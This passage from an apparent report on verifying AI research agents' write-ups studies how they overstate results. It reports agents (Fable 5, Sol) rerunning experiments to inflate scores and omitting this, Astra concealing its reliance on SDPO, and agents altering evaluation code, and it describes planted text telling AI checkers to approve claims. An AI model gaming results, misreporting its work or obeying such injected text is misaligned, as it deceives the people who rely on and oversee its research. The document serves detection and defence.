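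Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both agents recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly and for only some of its metrics, while Sol's did not mention them. Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents were cheating, confused or behaving incoherently.

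Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's, assessed generously, achieved 35% of SDPO's gain but made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. The drop reflects both corrections, so it doesn't measure the effect of the reruns alone.

Even the remaining gain seems to have come from existing methods that Sol had access to. Both write-ups barely acknowledged earlier work but explained in detail the agents' mechanisms, which did little. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, reached the highest score in a later test by building on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Astra never mentioned SDPO as its starting point, although it had searched the code for that name. A citation check like the one for the Deloitte report would miss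 such omissions because it tests only the sources that a report cites.

These are early results from one task, so they are no guide to how often agents report selectively.

### How equal runs produce a gain

Take an invented example in which an agent trains a model five times with the same new method and tests it on three datasets. The method's true score on each dataset is 60.0%, the same as the baseline's.

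| Run | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.1 | 61.8 | 60.2 | 60.4 |
| 2 | 61.9 | 58.7 | 59.5 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 60.3 | 59.6 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| 4 | 58.6 | 60.4 | 61.6 | 60.2 |
| 5 | 60.1 | 59.5 | 60.3 | 60.0 |
| All runs | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |

The agent reports the best result for each dataset (61.9, 61.8 and 61.6), which average 61.8, an apparent gain of 1.8 points. Each number is in the results file under the right method and dataset, so a claim-by-claim check passes them all. But they come from different runs (2, 1 and 4), and no single trained model averaged more than 60.4.

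The size of the effect is easy to predict. If the scores of k equal runs follow a normal distribution with average μ and standard deviation σ, the best of them is expected to score

μ + c_k × σ

where c_k depends only on the number of runs. For two runs it is 1/√π, or 0.56. If the agent instead picks the one run with the highest average over three datasets, the inflation is smaller by a factor of √3, because chance differences between datasets partly cancel out. The table gives the expected gain in points for σ = 1.

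| Equal runs | Best result for each dataset | Best single run on three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.08 |

The last column assumes that a run's luck on one dataset is unrelated to its luck on the others. In practice, a good run tends to do well on several datasets, which narrows the difference between the columns. Either way, the maximum overstates true performance more as runs are added, even though the average becomes more reliable.

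A lucky run may produce a model that really is better than the other four, and using that model is fine. But the report makes a claim about the method, and someone who trains one model with that method should expect 60.0.

Selection does less harm when the report discloses it and applies it equally to all competitors. *InnoGym* (2025), a benchmark of agents' ability to innovate, states that it reports the best of three runs for each configuration. Readers can allow for an inflation of about 0.85σ, and comparisons between agents stay roughly fair, except that an agent with failed runs has had fewer chances at a high score.

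Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect that inserting values directly from result files would remove most of the misattribution they found. That wouldn't help here, because software would insert 61.9 as accurately as 60.0.

### What would catch the missing part

A claim-by-claim check starts from what the report contains, without verifying the records behind it. It can therefore miss omissions, conclusions without enough support, faults in the experiment and errors in the source table, each of which needs a different remedy.

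| Problem | What would catch it | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted results | Comparing a full list of runs with the report | Logs from the system that ran the jobs | Low, mostly lookups |
| Choices made after seeing the results | A plan fixed in advance | The dated plan and any changes to it | Little computing, but less freedom for the writer |
| A conclusion that goes beyond the data | Testing it against every relevant result | Complete result tables, sometimes the simulator | A lookup or an extra run |
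| A wrong source table | Rebuilding the table from the raw output | Raw output and evaluation code | Low if someone saved the output |
| A faulty experiment | Repeating it, preferably with new code | Data, settings and hardware | Up to the cost of the original |

### From the records to the report

In the checks described in earlier sections, the checker takes a claim and looks for its record. To find omissions, the checker also has to take each run in the records and look for it in the report.

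A program can list every job, group runs that differ only in their random seed, and compare each group's number of runs and average with the report. In the example, it would find five runs on dataset 1 with an average of 60.0, while the report gives a single value of 61.9 and doesn't mention the other four runs. The gate can then return the draft with a request for the number of runs and the rule for choosing among them.

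Grouping is harder when runs are only nearly identical. If an agent changes a trivial setting each time, a program that looks for exact repeats will count five runs as five different experiments. A person or a model then has to judge whether the setting matters.

Many omissions are also legitimate, because a long project produces test runs, crashes and abandoned ideas, and a report that described them all would be unreadable. An appendix can give the totals, and the checker can recalculate each main result with the omitted runs included. If the conclusion changes, the gate should hold the report. Crashed runs need the same check, because a method that fails in one run out of five looks better when the report averages only the other four.

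The agent's transcript can help explain the gaps. A reviewer in a fresh session would not see Fable 5's remark about fishing for checkpoints. A final check could have one reviewer read the report without the transcript and another search the transcript for the reasons behind reruns.

### A plan fixed in advance

A list of runs doesn't show why the agent stopped at five. It may have planned five, or planned one and continued until the result looked good. A plan that the system stores before the first run, with a date and a content hash, can show which happened. The plan should list the datasets, the metric, the baseline, the number of runs and the method for combining their results.

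A plan also limits choices that involve no randomness. *ИИ может найти нужные данные в научной статье, выполнить расчёты* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes an attempt to reproduce a published astronomy result. The researchers defined 12 analyses of the same data in advance, combining different ways of selecting objects, masking parts of the sky and correcting the measured distances. Their estimates of one length ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years), and only one analysis matched the published value of about 2.70.

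An agent that ran all 12 analyses and reported only its preferred result would still pass a check against its own files. These researchers finished every analysis before they learned which one matched the published value, and they did not use that value to choose settings or decide when to stop.

A strict plan can hinder exploration, because agents often learn from early results what to try next. The usual compromise is to allow changes but record them, and to label results from unplanned analyses as exploratory. The gate can then require a new run under a fixed plan before the report presents an exploratory result as its main finding.

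### A conclusion that the agent's own table contradicts

A report can print all its results and still draw a conclusion that they don't support. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, gave coding agents a simulation of a light detector in ice and asked them whether the arrival times of light could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons, passing nearby.

An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed using the spread of arrival times within each event. It argued that electrons set off showers of secondary particles, so their light would be more spread out in time than light from muons "across all impact parameters" (at every distance between the particle's path and the detector). The agent's own runs gave these average spreads in nanoseconds.

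| Distance | Electrons | Muons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 5.68 | 4.73 |
| 20 m | 9.10 | 10.25 |
| 25 m | 6.61 | 8.84 |

The claim holds at 10 metres and fails at the other two distances. A report could include all six numbers and match the records exactly. A program that extracts only numbers would skip the claim because it contains none. A checker that looks up every row when a claim contains "all" would need three comparisons to refute it.

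Even the result at 10 metres is weak support. Each run simulated only 50 events, and 10 of 25 such runs at this distance reversed the order of muons and electrons. The agent made the claim even though it had been told to write a section titled "What could be wrong", including a way each conclusion might fail at another distance.

Eulig proposes an external check. The checker derives a prediction from the agent's explanation, such as "electrons will have the larger spread at 20 metres". The prediction must concern conditions that the agent did not use to support its claim. The checker then compares it with data from those conditions. If the prediction fails, the claim goes to a person. The check needs at most one extra simulation run, and in Eulig's cases the agents had already produced the data.

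Among 28 attempts by three models, Eulig found seven in which an agent defended a valid-looking result with an explanation that was wrong or too general. The check flagged four. Eulig caught the other three only by recalculating a measure already known to be sound, and a checker of truly new research might not have such a measure. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the cases, so catching all seven doesn't show how many such errors the checks would catch in future reports. A pass is also weaker evidence than a failure, because a wrong explanation can still give correct predictions under every condition tested.

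### Wrong tables and faulty experiments

Suppose the summary table for models A, B and C contains last week's result for model C because a script read an old file. The writer correctly copies 84.1% from row C, and the checker confirms that the two numbers match. The error will show up only if a program recalculates the figure from the answers model C gave in the run named in the plan. That is easy if the system saved those answers, but impossible if it saved only the summary.

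Rebuilding the table can't expose a fault in the run itself. For example, if the test questions had leaked into the training data, every rebuilt score would be as inflated as the original. Rerunning the same code can expose invented or unstable results, but it repeats any bug in that code. Writing new code from the plan is a better test, but it takes more work and can lead to more disagreements.

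Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a study of 936 AI agents in which one laboratory's agents created a journal. Executing code and data there exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text. This is some evidence that running the work helps find flaws, but the article gives no rates, so it is unclear how much it helps.

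The number of repeats depends on the size of the gain. If the method and the baseline each run n times, the difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For a gain Δ to be twice its standard error,

n = 8 × (σ / Δ)²

With a standard deviation of 1 point, three runs each are enough to detect a gain of 1.8 points, but detecting a gain of 0.5 points takes 32 runs each. A gate should therefore repeat runs only for results that the main conclusion depends on.

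Repeating only the final training takes much less compute than having an agent redo the whole project. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, and a single agent run could last eight days on eight H200 processors, or 1,536 GPU-hours.

A repeated experiment can also disagree with the original for innocent reasons. The astronomy researchers found that 11 of 13 *Nature* papers were too ambiguous to determine a single sequence of analysis steps. In their 12-way test, the decisive correction was in the paper, but the agents did not connect it with the result until the analysis showed its effect. A mismatch may mean that the checker misunderstood the paper, and a match may be luck. The person who repeats the work needs the code and settings as well as the text.

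*EPOCH* (Guo, Mo and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these remedies in one research system, which is not part of Epoch AI's test. The system sets explicit terms for each task, tries to refute promising results and replays them independently, so that the evidence fits the strength and scope of each claim. Its high benchmark scores are evidence that it finds good solutions, but they don't measure how many misleading claims it stops.

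### Records that the writer cannot edit

All these checks depend on the records. If the writer can edit the result files, it can change 84.07 to 86.73 and then report 86.7%, which will match the files. It can also delete four of five runs, and a check that the report covers every recorded run will find nothing missing. Song's review logs had a similar weakness because the session under study wrote them.

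The evaluation code and the test answers should be outside the writer's reach, because protecting the result files alone is not enough. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research in which agents altered evaluation code or leaked held-out data when they had the opportunity. If an agent alters the evaluation script, a protected result file will still store that script's output.

The safest source is the system that runs the jobs. When the agent submits a job, this system can record the command, code version, settings, seed and start time. A separate process can then evaluate the model and save the score somewhere the agent can read but not write.

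To make deletions visible, each log entry can include a hash of the previous one:

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, r_i)

Here r_i is the new record, H is the hash function and h_i is the resulting code. Removing the record of run 3 changes every later code. This protects the log only if someone other than the writer keeps a copy of the latest code, because otherwise the writer could recalculate the whole chain.

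Another easy check is to compare the agent's log with an independent total. Suppose the computing centre recorded 3,000 GPU-hours of use by the agent, but the runs in its log add up to 1,900. The missing 1,100 hours might be harmless test jobs or a series of unreported experiments, and the gate should hold the report until the difference is explained.

Such records take little computing power, but keeping them requires control over the environment where the agent works. A company can set this up for its own agents, but a reader who receives only a PDF and a folder of results has to trust whoever kept the files.

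### Text that misleads the checker

Genuine records can still mislead a language model used as a checker, because it receives its instructions and its evidence as text in the same prompt. It may follow a sentence in the evidence as if it were an instruction. A web page could contain an instruction for AI reviewers to approve every claim that cites it. A log could contain a comment that a person has already verified the results, which an agent may have written in good faith hours earlier.

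A program that reads one cell of a table is not affected by such text, which is a good reason to use programs for lookups. When a model has to interpret a passage, software can give it only the relevant extract, marked as evidence, and allow only a few fixed verdicts. The model should not be able to edit the report, change the records or release the text. It should also have to quote the words that support its verdict, so that a program can check that they appear in the source and a person can judge whether they concern the claim.

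These precautions reduce the risk but don't remove it, because the extract the model needs may itself contain a misleading sentence. If a source contains text addressed to the checker, or a statement that its contents have been verified, the gate should send the claims that depend on that source to a person.
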